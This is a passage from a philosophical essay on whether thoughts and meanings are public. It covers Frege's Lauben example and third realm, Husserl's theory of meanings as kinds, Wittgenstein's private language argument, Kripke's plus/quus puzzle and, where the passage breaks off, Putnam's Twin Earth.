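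Dr Lauben's thought about his own wound is the hardest case for the claim that thoughts are public. In Frege's story, Lauben says "I have been wounded". A few days later Leo Peter, who heard him, reports that Dr Gustav Lauben has been wounded. Rudolf Lingens hears both statements, but he does not know Lauben personally and does not realise that Lauben made the first. He could therefore accept the first and doubt the second. Frege concludes that Lauben and Peter expressed different thoughts.

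The difficulty also arises with proper names. Peter thinks of Lauben as the only doctor living in a certain house. Herbert Garner knows only that Lauben was born on 13 September 1875 in a particular town. According to Frege, the two men attach different thoughts to "Dr Gustav Lauben has been wounded" and, as far as the name is concerned, do not speak the same language. By this standard, if Ruth thinks of Venus as the second planet from the Sun and Tomasz thinks of it as the bright dot his teacher pointed out, they may not share a thought when they both say that Venus is a planet. Frege said that a name ought to have a single sense for everyone who uses it, but that it often does not matter if this requirement is not met. So the claim that thoughts are public means only that people can share them, and two people who use the same sentence may still express different thoughts.

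Garner could share Peter's thought by learning where Lauben lives, but neither of them can think of Lauben in the special way Lauben is presented to himself. Lauben cannot communicate the thought that depends on this way of thinking of himself, so when he speaks to others, he must use "I" in a sense they can grasp, such as "the person who is speaking to you at this moment".

Frege does not say that this private thought is an idea. Whether Lauben has been wounded does not depend on his thinking so, and the thought might therefore be true without having a bearer. But the argument from the Pythagorean theorem cannot show that the thought is not an idea, because it starts from the fact that many people accept or reject the same thing, and nobody else can accept or reject Lauben's thought about himself. Frege needs a separate argument, perhaps that Lauben could be mistaken about being wounded.

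The example also casts doubt on step 4. Suppose Garner denies that Gustav Lauben has been wounded, while Peter believes that Dr Lauben has been wounded. Frege counts what Garner denies and what Peter believes as different thoughts, but he accepts that thoughts which differ only in how they present the same man are true or false together. So Garner and Peter cannot both be right, even though neither rejects the very thought the other accepts. People who are thinking about the same thing can therefore disagree even if they don't share a thought about it.

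A common science requires more than this. Peter cannot refute Garner, or use Garner's information as a premise, until one of them learns that Dr Lauben and Gustav Lauben are the same man. If every mathematician thought of right-angled triangles in a way that no colleague could share, they would have to find a similar link before they could use each other's proofs. Frege can therefore replace step 4 with the weaker claim that one person's reasoning can serve another only if they share thoughts or can find out how their thoughts are related. Private ways of thinking would make joint work harder or impossible, even if everyone were thinking about the same triangles.

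Frege's treatment of time raises a further problem. He held that someone who wants to express today the thought she expressed yesterday with "today" must use "yesterday" instead. Suppose that Ruth says at eleven on Monday night, "It has been sunny today". At half past midnight, not realizing that the day has changed, she still accepts this sentence but denies "It was sunny yesterday", because she thinks yesterday was Sunday. On Frege's account, the two sentences express one thought, although she accepts one and rejects the other. He must either count them as two thoughts or restrict his test to people who have kept track of the time. If he restricts it, he needs a reason not to restrict it also to people who know who is speaking. Under that second restriction, Lauben's "I have been wounded" and Peter's "He has been wounded" might express one thought after all.

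### Grasping, judging and asserting

If Ruth and Tomasz disagree about a theorem, they must be judging the same thing. Frege called it a thought, and separated it from the judgment by comparing statements with yes-or-no questions. "Is Venus a planet?" and "Venus is a planet" contain the same thought, but the question adds a request for an answer, and the statement adds an assertion. Someone who understands the question has already grasped the thought without judging whether it is true. Frege held that scientists usually begin by grasping a thought in this way, then investigate, and only then recognise it as true. Kamangar notes that he allowed that years of work might separate grasping a thought from recognising its truth. Frege also considered false thoughts useful, since people often reach a truth by grasping a falsehood and coming to deny it.

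To assert something is to make a judgement known to others, and this takes more than the grammatical form of a statement. An actor who says on stage that the king is dead is neither asserting it nor lying, because he is not speaking in earnest. Adding "it is true that" would not make his words an assertion, since he could say that in character too. A sentence can also convey more than it asserts. Calling a horse a "steed" or a "nag" may stir different ideas and moods in a listener, but Frege held that the choice of word does not change the thought expressed.

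Frege explained the metaphor of grasping by comparing the contents of consciousness with the contents of a hand. A hand contains its bones and muscles, but it also "contains" whatever it is holding, which is much more foreign to it. To speak of grasping a thought is to liken it to the thing held. In the 1897 manuscript he wrote that such metaphors are essentially right, because what we grasp is already there and we only take possession of it.

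In *Der Gedanke*, Frege tried to make our grasp of thoughts seem less strange by showing that ordinary perception also depends on something non-sensible. Two people see a tree in the same place although their visual impressions differ, and a creature might have visual impressions without seeing things. So seeing a tree must require something besides impressions, and Frege says this addition is "nothing sensible". Without it, everyone would remain shut in an inner world. If something non-sensible can connect us with trees, he suggests, it might also connect us with thoughts, even where sense impressions play no part. This argument answers people who think only the senses can connect us with anything outside the mind, but it leaves the non-sensible addition unexplained.

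Frege also had to explain how something timeless can affect what people do. He answered that a thought does nothing by itself, but takes effect when someone grasps it and takes it to be true. A builder who accepts the Pythagorean theorem may decide to cut a beam to a certain length, and that decision sets wood and tools moving. Unlike a hammer, which changes slightly when one person hands it to another, a thought stays the same when people communicate it, except in inessential properties such as whether Tomasz grasped it today.

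Frege's account still does not explain what makes an act of thinking the grasping of one thought rather than another. When Ruth thinks on Tuesday that Venus is a planet, the "something" in her consciousness must be aimed at that thought and not at the thought that Mars is a planet. If that something were a mental picture, all the difficulties about ideas would return.

### Is there a third realm?

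Frege concluded from the argument about the theorem that thoughts are neither things in the outer world nor ideas, and that "a third realm must be recognised". Like ideas, the members of this realm cannot be perceived with the senses, but like physical things, they need no bearer. He wrote that the Pythagorean theorem was true before anyone discovered it, much as a planet interacted with other planets before anyone had seen it.

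Burge (1992), in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, reads Frege literally, as a platonist, someone who believes that certain things exist outside space and time and depend on nothing mental, linguistic or social for their existence or nature. Burge points out that Frege said thoughts are independent of thinking in the same way that a pencil is independent of the hand that grasps it, and that in decades of writing he never added that this independence rests on some deeper human practice. Burge argues that a philosopher who believed that it did would have said so. He also thinks Frege uses the third realm to explain why many people can contribute to one science.

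This view seems to make it mysterious how reasoning could tell us anything about the third realm. Burge finds an answer in Frege's account of logic. Judging aims at truth, so anyone who judges is subject to the laws of truth, and acknowledging the simplest of these laws, at least implicitly, is part of having reason. On this view, a being with no relation to logical truths would not be a thinker, so thinkers need no special means of access to them. This is a promising answer for the basic laws of logic, which were Burge's concern. It does not extend to the thought that Venus is a planet, since a perfectly rational person might never have heard of Venus.

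Rousse defends a rival reading, taken from Thomas Ricketts and Wolfgang Carl, on which Frege's contrast between thoughts and ideas reflects two things people do with language. Ruth and Tomasz contradict each other if she asserts that a tree is on the left and he asserts that it is not, but not if she sighs contentedly after dinner and he groans because he has eaten too much. Ricketts takes talk of a third realm to be a way of "systematically redescribing selected features of our linguistic practices", not a claim that a further region of reality explains those practices.

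The linguistic reading also suggests what the "something" in consciousness might be. Rousse proposes that when Ruth thinks that 5 + 7 = 12, she is aware of the sentence, or of a mental image of it, and that her thinking aims at the thought because the sentence expresses it. This explains more than the metaphor of aiming alone, but it leaves open what gives the sentence its sense and what Ruth must be able to do to understand it.

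The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* objects that the non-sensible addition cannot be language, because language works through perceptible marks and sounds. Rousse can reply that he means the *capacity* to understand language, which nobody perceives. A passage quoted in the same entry is harder to accommodate. Shortly before his death in 1925, Frege wrote that human beings cannot be conscious of a thought without connecting it with some sentence, but that this is due to human nature, not the nature of thoughts. He saw no contradiction in supposing that other beings could grasp the same thoughts without putting them into perceptible form.

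An 1882 essay, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, suggests why Frege thought humans are different. He held that sense impressions are so vivid that they would dominate our attention if we had no symbols. He compared inventing symbols to discovering how to use the wind to sail against it, since symbols are themselves perceptible but free us from what we happen to be perceiving. All this supports Rousse's claim that humans grasp thoughts through language. It counts against the further claim that talk of thoughts only redescribes linguistic practice, because beings without language could not take part in the practice but could still grasp the thoughts.

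The dispute between Burge and Rousse also depends on how literally Frege meant his words. Burge sees no sign that Frege divided his statements into factual claims and claims of some other kind. Rousse replies that Frege often apologised for his metaphors, including "grasp", and asks why "third realm" should not be a metaphor too. "Third realm" may well be a metaphor, at least in suggesting a place, but a metaphor can still convey a factual claim. Frege used "grasp" to convey that the thing grasped already existed. The evidence about what Frege believed favours Burge.

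Frege's argument rules out identifying thoughts with physical things or with particular ideas, but it establishes a third realm only if no other option remains. Kamangar describes an alternative that she also finds in Frege. On her account, a thought's truth is timeless and independent of minds because it depends on how things are, but for a thought to exist is for thinkers with common capacities to be able to share it. This would allow for a common science without a separate realm, although Lauben's thought about himself is an awkward case because nobody else can share it.

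The third realm also only partly explains how people can have a common science. If Ruth and Tomasz grasp the same thought in that realm, they have something to agree or disagree about. But the realm contains countless thoughts, and its existence does not explain how two people with different ideas and histories both manage to grasp the right one.

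## Husserl on meanings that many acts can share

Frege did not explain how Ruth and Tomasz, with their different ideas and histories, both grasp the same thought. In the second volume of the *Logical Investigations* (1901), Husserl explains shared meaning without appealing to grasping. When Ruth and Tomasz each think that Venus is a planet, they perform two acts of thinking of the same kind, and that kind is the meaning they share.

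### What an utterance reveals, what it means and what it refers to

Husserl distinguished signs that merely indicate something from signs that have a meaning. A volcanic eruption may indicate that the Earth's interior is molten, because it gives people a reason to believe this, but it has no meaning in the way a sentence does. In conversation, words both indicate something and have a meaning. If Ruth says that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in a point, her sentence has a meaning, and her saying it gives listeners a reason to believe that she thinks so. Husserl called this way of revealing the speaker's state of mind "intimation".

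If Tomasz asks what the sentence means, Ruth will repeat the claim about triangles, perhaps in simpler words, rather than describe her state of mind. The claim is not about her, and unlike her act of judging, it has no beginning or end.

Words also keep their meaning when someone thinks silently. Husserl argued that they then don't "intimate" the thinker's experiences, or give evidence of them, because the thinker is already having those experiences and needs no evidence. The words may also be only imagined, and a word that nobody has spoken or written cannot be evidence. His argument needs only the cases in which people don't discover what they believe by talking to themselves, though they sometimes do.

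Like Frege, Husserl distinguished meaning from reference. "The victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" differ in meaning but both refer to Napoleon. Conversely, "a horse" has the same meaning whether someone applies it to Bucephalus or to a cart-horse. Frege used the German word *Bedeutung*, which ordinarily means "meaning", for the object an expression refers to. Husserl thought this was too far from normal usage and used the word for what Frege called sense.

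### Meanings as kinds

Husserl compared meanings to the colour of several slips of red paper. Each slip has its own instance of red. Burning a slip destroys that instance but does not damage the kind red, which is not located in any of the slips. Similarly, when Ruth and Tomasz each think that Venus is a planet, each act of thinking has its own feature that makes it a thought with that content. The meaning is the kind to which both features belong. Husserl called such kinds "ideal species", where "ideal" means outside time, not perfect.

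Two slips are the same red if they are coloured in the same way. They don't also have to be related to some third thing. If meanings are kinds, Ruth and Tomasz likewise need only think in the same way to share a meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege holds that people who think the same thing have a single sense as the content of their thoughts, while Husserl holds that each person has a separate content and that these contents are exactly similar instances of one kind.

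This also explains why people are rarely aware of meanings. When Ruth thinks that Venus is a planet, she is thinking about Venus. According to Husserl, she thinks about the proposition itself only when she reflects on it, for example when she reasons that it cannot be true because it implies something false.

Husserl accepted some abstract objects. He considered a law of mechanics an object in the same sense as Paris, though he thought it absurd to place such objects in a heavenly realm or a divine mind. But we seem to need kinds anyway to describe things as ordinary as coloured paper, so his account adds less to the world than one that posits a special realm of thoughts.

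Husserl also argued that we cannot replace kinds with mere resemblance, such as that between Ruth's act and Tomasz's. He held that things are always alike in some respect. Two slips are alike in colour because there is a colour that both have. If their colours were in turn merely alike, they would have to be alike in some further respect, and so on without end. This argument is not conclusive, because an opponent can treat resemblance as basic and deny that it needs explaining. But the dispute matters little here, since Ruth and Tomasz could contradict each other just as well if she accepted and he rejected exactly similar contents.

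Kinds can also exist without instances. Husserl thought there were countless meanings that nobody would ever think, some of them beyond human powers. Someone who forms a new concept is the first to think a meaning that already existed, as a painter might be the first to mix a certain shade.

### One content judged, asked and wished

In the Fifth Investigation, Husserl considers several people thinking about life on Mars. One judges that there are intelligent beings there, another asks whether there are, and another wishes there were. Their acts differ in quality (the kind of attitude) but have the same matter (the content). The matter determines both which object an act is about and, in words the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "the precise way in which it is meant". So a thought about equilateral triangles and a thought about equiangular triangles differ in matter, even though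 they concern the same figures.

Neither quality nor matter can occur alone. Nobody can wish without wishing for something, and even someone who merely entertains a possibility takes some attitude to it. *Matter and Quality of the Intentional Act* explains that Husserl called quality and matter together the act's "intentional essence", so the people thinking about Mars share only part of that essence.

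Frege also let statements and yes-or-no questions share a thought, but he did not count the sense of a wish as a thought, because wishes are neither true nor false. Husserl's notion of matter is broader and also covers perceptions and memories, including those nobody has put into words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that, for Husserl, language gets its meaning from the aboutness of thought and experience.

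The word "I" poses a problem for this account. Suppose Ruth and Tomasz each think "I am tired", and their acts are exactly alike. Then their acts share a kind of matter, and since matter fixes the object, both thoughts should be about the same person. But hers is about Ruth and his is about Tomasz. Husserl gave "I" two layers of meaning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One is its constant function of designating the speaker, and the speaker's self-awareness supplies the other on each occasion. This helps only if Ruth's self-awareness differs in kind from Tomasz's, and doesn't merely belong to someone else.

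Husserl claimed that we could in principle replace every such expression with one that has a fixed meaning, but admitted that in most cases nobody would ever manage it. In the foreword to the 1913 edition, he called his earlier treatment "an act of violence" and added that, strictly speaking, all statements about matters of experience are of this type. So the theory of kinds fits geometry well but is harder to defend for a sentence like "Venus is bright tonight".

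### Understanding without mental pictures

Frege's best reason for denying that thoughts are kinds of idea was that mental pictures do not fall into the right kinds. Husserl agreed about pictures. To test the view that understanding a sentence means having suitable pictures, he observed himself reading the sentence that every algebraic equation of odd degree has at least one real root. He found an image of an open book, which he recognised as Serret's *Algebra*, and, with the word "root", the sign √. Neither is a picture of what the sentence is about. He had also read the sentence many times before and understood it without any relevant image.

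Husserl answered the objection that mental pictures pass too quickly for anyone to notice. People can often observe that they understand something, and if their understanding were an aspect of a picture, it would be strange for them to notice that aspect but not the picture. Some meanings also can't be pictured. Mathematicians can prove that there is no regular solid with ten faces, and they must understand "regular decahedron" to do so. Husserl's evidence comes largely from introspection, which is not always reliable, but one clear case of understanding without a picture is enough to show that pictures are not necessary for understanding.

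Understanding is not a feeling of familiarity either. Someone who learned Greek verses at school may still find them familiar long after forgetting what they mean. Husserl noted that the meaning can suddenly come back while the words sound the same as before. He concluded that what returns is an act of meaning, which he called a "meaning-intention". If he is right, one can reply to Frege that acts can be of the same kind because of how they mean something, even when the mental pictures that accompany them differ. Philosophers today who hold that content depends on conscious experience often appeal to such an experience of understanding.

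### Empty meanings and what fulfils them

At noon Ruth tells Tomasz that Venus will be above the church tower after sunset. He understands her, although he can't see the planet yet, so his intention is what Husserl calls "empty". At dusk he sees Venus above the tower. His perception "fulfils" the intention, because the planet appears to him just as he had meant it. A glimpse through cloud would fulfil it only in part.

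Fulfilment differs from belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can be sure, without any evidence, that her candidate will win next year's election. She can also see a stick that looks bent in water without believing that it is bent.

Tomasz understood the same sentence at noon and at dusk, so its meaning did not come from seeing Venus. Husserl argued that if it had, most of our reading would be only looking at marks. He also used this distinction to explain why a phrase like "round square" has a meaning, unlike "Green is or", although nothing could ever fulfil it. His contemporary Anton Marty observed that people could not deny that round squares exist if they did not understand the words.

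Husserl still thought that people need to look at examples when the meanings of words shade into one another, and that certain knowledge always requires fulfilment. His argument shows that any particular act of understanding can occur without a matching perception, but not that someone who had never perceived anything could understand a language. In the same way, the fact that any one coin could be a forgery does not show that all coins could be.

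### Numerals and chess pieces

Calculation seems to be thinking with meaningless signs. Husserl had stressed in his earlier work that mere signs stand in for concepts in arithmetic, and in the First Investigation he explained this with chess. A chess piece matters to the game only because of the rules, and players could replace the ivory and wood with anything else. The rules give the piece what he called a "games-meaning", and the rules for calculating give numerals one too.

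Numerals also have their original arithmetical meaning. To solve *x* + 3 = 7, a pupil may move the 3 to the other side and change its sign. She is using the signs as counters, and her result, *x* = 4, is a move the rules allow. If she then reads the signs in their original sense, they express a truth about numbers. According to Husserl, people switch between the two meanings without noticing, which spares them a lot of mental work. He therefore rejected the idea that they calculate with meaningless marks.

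The role leaves out what the signs are about, and hence what makes a rule a good one. Suppose a teacher lets pupils cancel *x* from both sides of any equation. Everyone can follow the rule, and from *x*² = *x* they will get *x* = 1, but they will miss the solution *x* = 0. To see the fault, someone has to consider the numbers, or at least a stricter set of rules that people trust because they give correct results for numbers. Husserl insisted that calculation with signs needs this kind of justification, with clear limits on where it applies.

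The comparison leaves open whether some role could supply the missing meaning. Chess has no rules for applying its pieces to anything outside the game, but people use numerals to count sheep and split bills. Someone could argue that these uses are also part of a numeral's role, and that all its uses together give it its meaning.

### Whether only a conscious being can mean something

Delaney (2014), in *Husserl's Dyadic Semantics*, finds two accounts of meaning in the *Investigations* that appear to conflict. One treats meanings as publicly available and independent of anyone's acts, and the other treats meaning as a kind of experience. Delaney traces the first mainly to the logician Bernard Bolzano and the second mainly to Brentano. The theory of ideal species promises to reconcile them, because a kind does not depend on any particular instance. But a kind can outlast all its instances and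 still be a kind that only certain things could instantiate. The difficulty runs as follows:

1. To think something is to perform an act that instantiates the corresponding meaning.
2. The acts that can instantiate a meaning are conscious experiences.
3. So only a conscious being can think anything.

If this argument is sound, contents can be public and still be unavailable to a system without experience. Ruth and Tomasz could share the thought that Venus is a planet because both are conscious in the relevant way, while a machine that printed the same sentence would not share it. Husserl accepts that no one owns a content, but it would not follow that machines can think.

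It would also bring Husserl close to content psychologism, which is compatible with his attack on psychologism about logic the year before. In the *Prolegomena*, he had said that a theory consists of truths, not acts. *Logic and Formal Ontology* (1989) nevertheless describes his logic as taking seriously the idea that mental acts constitute theories. He can hold both views if the truths are kinds to which such acts belong.

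The argument depends on the second premise. Husserl used "act" to mean an intentional experience, so he never seriously considered unconscious acts of meaning. But he identified the matter of an act by its function, which is to fix an object and a way of meaning it. Someone who had seen only wooden triangles might think a triangle has to be made of wood. Husserl studied meaning only by reflecting on his own experience, and he may similarly have mistaken consciousness for a necessary part of meaning.

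A defender could reply that experience fixes the object, so nothing would fix it if experience were removed. Husserl did not think that sensations alone could fix it. He imagined a consciousness with the same sensations as ours but no prior experience, and held that it would perceive no trees and hear no dogs barking, because it would not take its sensations as presenting objects. It lacks a further conscious act, the "interpretation" of the sensations. But Husserl does not explain what makes this act an interpretation of one thing rather than another. Until someone does, we have no strong reason to think either that an unconscious state could fix the object or that it could not.

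### The object as someone means it

In his 1913 foreword, Husserl wrote that the First Investigation had stressed the side of meaning that belongs to the act and neglected the side that belongs to what the act is about. In *Ideas*, published the same year, he called the neglected side the "noema", roughly the object as someone means it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone looking at a red barn. She can describe her experience, an act of perception that might last a few seconds. She can also describe the barn as it appears to her, red at the front and with a back she cannot see. Her experience is not red at the front, so this second description is not about the act.

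Besides the visible side, the noema includes the barn's identity, which Husserl marked with an "X". If she walks round and finds that the back is grey, she therefore learns something about the same barn. The noema also includes a "horizon" of other ways the barn could appear. Even from the front, she takes it to have a back of some colour or other.

Interpreters disagree about what a noema is. Dagfinn Føllesdal takes it to be an abstract entity like a Fregean sense, but belonging to perceptions and other acts as well as to words. On his reading, the woman sees the barn by way of the noema but does not see the noema itself. John Drummond takes the noema to be the barn itself, considered from a particular perspective.

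Føllesdal's reading handles hallucinations more easily, because a sense can present a barn even if there is no barn. Drummond must explain how a nonexistent barn can be the object of an experience from any perspective. But Føllesdal shares Frege's difficulty in explaining how a mind connects with an abstract sense, whereas Drummond needs no intermediary between the woman and the barn. Husserl's texts are hard to use as evidence for either reading because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his method in *Ideas* sets aside whether the objects of experience exist.

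On either reading, a noema is not part of an act, and more than one person can mean the same object in the same way. This weakens the argument that only conscious beings can think, because a content is no longer a kind of experience. Husserl still introduced noemata as what conscious acts are directed at, and he did not consider any other acts that might have them. But he can no longer require consciousness on the grounds that contents are made of it. He would need a separate argument that a thinker must be conscious to mean something.

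### How writing preserves a meaning

In "The Origin of Geometry", an essay written in 1936, Husserl asked how an insight that first occurred to one person could become available to everyone. The first geometer could repeat a proof, recognise it as the same proof, and lead companions to the same insight by explaining it. But companions forget and die, and with speech alone the theorem might be lost with them. Writing allows people to communicate without being present, and a text remains available even while nobody is thinking about its meaning.

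A reader can accept a written theorem passively or can "reactivate" it, Husserl's term for thinking it through again. Suppose Tomasz reads that the altitudes of a triangle meet at a single point. He may understand the sentence, believe it and use it in his homework, or he may also work through the proof and see why the altitudes must meet. The difference resembles the one between an empty meaning and a fulfilled one.

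Husserl worried that a science could hand down its results as tools long after its practitioners had lost the insight behind them. He thought it mattered that someone could retrace every step back to the axioms, but he did not think geometers should do so before starting work. He conceded that modern geometry would be impossible if they had to.

In 1901, Husserl held that whether anyone ever expresses a meaning is incidental to it. In 1936 he still held that there is only one Pythagorean theorem, however many languages people state it in, but he now thought it could become fully available to everyone only through writing. Written marks, however, preserve a meaning only for readers who can think it again. For about three thousand years, nobody could read the clay tablets written in Linear B, an early Greek script. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered it by combining patterns in the signs with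 guesses about Cretan place names, and people could again think what the scribes had written.

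## Whether one mind's inner states settle what it thinks

Ventris could decipher Linear B because its signs stood for things other people could know about, such as places on Crete. Similarly, a patient enough reader could decipher a diary written in a secret code. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there could be no language that only its speaker could understand, with words standing for sensations that only the speaker could know. Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge later devised thought experiments that challenged the broader assumption that everything inside a person's mind, taken together, settles what that person thinks.

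### A diary of private sensations

Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation. Whenever he has it, he writes "S". He cannot define the sign in words, because other people could understand the definition, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes, as if pointing to it inwardly. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

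1. "S" can be used to state something only if using it correctly differs from seeming to use it correctly.
2. The diarist has no earlier practice to rely on, so his act of concentration must create this difference.
3. When he next writes "S", he means either the kind of sensation he is having now or the kind he named before.
4. If he means the kind he is having now, he cannot be wrong, so he has not stated anything.
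5. If he means the kind he named before, something must already have settled what counts as that kind, and his act of concentration did not settle it.
6. So "S" has no meaning, even for him.

Step 5 is the hardest to accept. The case for it is that a single sensation belongs to many kinds. It may be at once a pain, a throb, a feeling in the left hand and the strongest feeling of the day, and concentrating harder does not select one of these kinds. When a teacher points to a card and says "sepia", her pupils understand because they already know she is naming a colour and not a shape. The diarist has no such background. He is not even entitled to assume that "S" names a sensation, since the word "sensation" belongs to the language he shares with others.

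Many critics have read Wittgenstein as complaining that the diarist cannot check his memory. They object that this complaint assumes verificationism, the view that a claim is meaningful only if someone could find out whether it is true. Today's sensation might be the same as Monday's even if nobody could tell. Memory can also mislead people about public objects, so the argument would seem to rule out ordinary language too.

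According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these critics misplace the doubt. The question is whether the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning that he could remember or forget, since even an unreliable memory has to be a memory of something definite. Wittgenstein compared relying on such a memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

This answers the charge of verificationism, because lacking a standard is different from lacking a way to check whether one has met it, but it does not prove that the diarist lacks a standard. Perhaps human minds naturally group some sensations together, and "S" picks out one of these groups without his having to choose it. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, concludes that the diary argument cannot be cogent, and also cites languages that are private only by accident in support. Suppose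 a woman feels a faint hum that nobody else could detect, and calls it "S". She seems able to name it, although, like the diarist, she cannot check her memory. But she can already use the words "sound" and "feeling" to classify what she is naming. Wittgenstein's argument is more convincing when applied to someone who starts without any shared concepts.

Wittgenstein also imagines the diarist finding that a manometer shows his blood pressure rising whenever he writes "S". The sign now has a use, and he can make mistakes with it. But it no longer matters whether he has "really" had the same sensation each time. "S" could mean the sensation of rising blood pressure, and a doctor could learn the word.

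In another of his examples, everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking into their own. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing at all, and people could still use the word with one another. In that case, the word's common meaning does not come from what is in the boxes. Wittgenstein was denying that "pain" gets its meaning by labelling an object that only one person can inspect, not that people have pains. He still needs the diary argument to show that people could not also attach a private meaning to "beetle".

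If the diary argument works, it supports a modest kind of publicity, which requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on how things seem to the speaker. It doesn't follow that a speaker needs other speakers. Someone isolated from birth on an island could still use marks to keep track of plants and tides, which exist whatever he thinks about them, and a visitor could learn his system. Some interpreters hold that Wittgenstein nevertheless took language to be essentially social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles these views by comparing language with chess, which is essentially a game for two although people sometimes play against themselves.

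Frege held that if thoughts were private ideas, nobody else could have Ruth's thought about Venus. Wittgenstein's argument goes further and suggests that a private idea would not give even Ruth a thought that she could have again next week. Matail (2024), in *Ideas, indexicals, and the private language in Frege's philosophy*, argues that Dr Lauben's thought about himself, by contrast, is not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because it should in principle be possible to express what Lauben means by "I".

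### 68 + 57

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem about every sign, including shared ones. Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he described.

Suppose that Tomasz has only ever added numbers below 57. Adults have a higher limit, but everyone has one. He now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells him that the answer should be 5, because until now he has used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus":

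*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All of Tomasz's past answers fit both functions; 7 plus 14 and 7 quus 14, for example, are both 21. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about Tomasz must make it false. The sceptic grants him a perfect memory and complete knowledge of his own mind and behaviour. If there is still no fact that made "plus" mean addition yesterday, there is none today, and the same reasoning applies to every word.

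Tomasz might reply that he learned a general rule for putting two groups together and counting them. But he has only counted groups up to a certain size, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The sceptic can also reinterpret a mental image or a special feeling of adding. Kripke's sceptic also rejects the answer that Tomasz grasps a Fregean sense. The sense of "plus" may determine that the answer is 125, but there must be some fact about Tomasz that makes him grasp this sense and not the sense of "quus". Frege's account of grasping did not supply that fact.

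A more promising answer appeals to dispositions. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, Tomasz was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked him for 68 + 57, so perhaps that disposition made "plus" mean addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three difficulties for this view.

The first is that Tomasz's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from "plus" only for these numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Perhaps Tomasz's disposition to add also extends to cases he will never reach. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could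 be near Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass, whereas Tomasz might need a brain the size of the universe to add such long numbers. With that brain he could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not mean he has the potential to do so now.

People can also be disposed to make mistakes. If a pupil always forgets to carry, he will say that 19 + 19 = 28. If his dispositions settled what he meant by "plus", he would mean a function for which 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren proposes that only stable dispositions count, and only under normal conditions, such as being sober and rested. But a sober, rested person might still mean some other function by "plus" and wrongly answer with the sum. To rule this out, Warren would have to make meaning addition one of the normal conditions, but that is what he set out to explain.

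The last difficulty is that a disposition determines what Tomasz *would* say, while the meaning of "plus" seems to determine what he *should* say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning determines what people ought to do. But they widely accept that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect, and this is enough to create the first two difficulties.

Under Kripke's "sceptical solution", there is still no fact about Tomasz that makes "plus" mean addition, but other people are entitled to *say* that he means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. This way of speaking is useful because anyone buying five apples needs a grocer who counts as they do. A person considered in isolation has nobody to agree with, so the solution also rules out a private language.

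But the whole community has added only finitely many numbers too, so its agreement is compatible with some version of "quus". Kripke uses this agreement only to justify what people say about Tomasz, so he need not claim that it makes 125 the right answer. However, this justification requires a rule about when to say that someone means addition, and the sceptic can ask what makes people follow that rule rather than one that differs from it from next year on. Boghossian and others conclude that the solution is incoherent, because it tries to explain talk about meaning without facts about meaning but relies on a distinction between correct and incorrect talk that requires such facts.

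Other philosophers reject the demand to explain meaning in more basic terms. John McDowell argues that the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in Tomasz's mind needs interpreting. A pupil who has learned to add does not first interpret the plus sign and then act on the interpretation. This stops the sceptic from asking for one interpretation after another, but it does not explain what the pupil acquired in learning to add. Claudine Verheggen, who builds on Donald Davidson, gives a more informative answer. She argues that a person must be aware of the possibility of being mistaken, and can become aware of it only by communicating with someone else about a world they share. If she is right, thinkers need a shared practice, even though the practice does not explain meaning in more basic terms.

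Reiland takes Kripke's main challenge to concern what a word means when a particular speaker uses it. Boghossian observes that the sceptic's argument applies equally to the content of mental states. So if a speaker answers the challenge by pointing to an intention to use "plus" for addition, the sceptic can ask what makes that intention about addition.

David Lewis thought the world helps settle what someone means. Adding is doing the same thing however large the numbers are, whereas quadding is doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Lewis held that this makes addition a more natural thing to mean. The idea of naturalness suits properties such as electric charge, but it is unclear whether it also applies to mathematical functions. Tomasz also seems to know what he means without considering which functions are natural. But if Lewis is right, what someone means can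 depend partly on something outside both their mind and their community's practice.

### Water on Twin Earth

Putnam gave the world a more concrete part to play. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, begins with two traditional assumptions. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it is true of. In a longer essay, "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", Putnam explains that the first assumption concerns psychological states in a "narrow" sense, which do not require anything to exist except the person who is in them. Being in pain is narrow. Being jealous of a neighbour is not, since there must be a neighbour. His argument is as follows:

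1. Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H₂O. It is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same.
2. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the liquids apart, Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth have exactly similar feelings, beliefs and inner monologues.
3. Oscar's word "water" is true only of H₂O, and his twin's is true only of XYZ.
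4. So a person's narrow psychological states do not determine the extension of the person's words.
5. So if meaning determines extension, narrow psychological states do not determine meaning.

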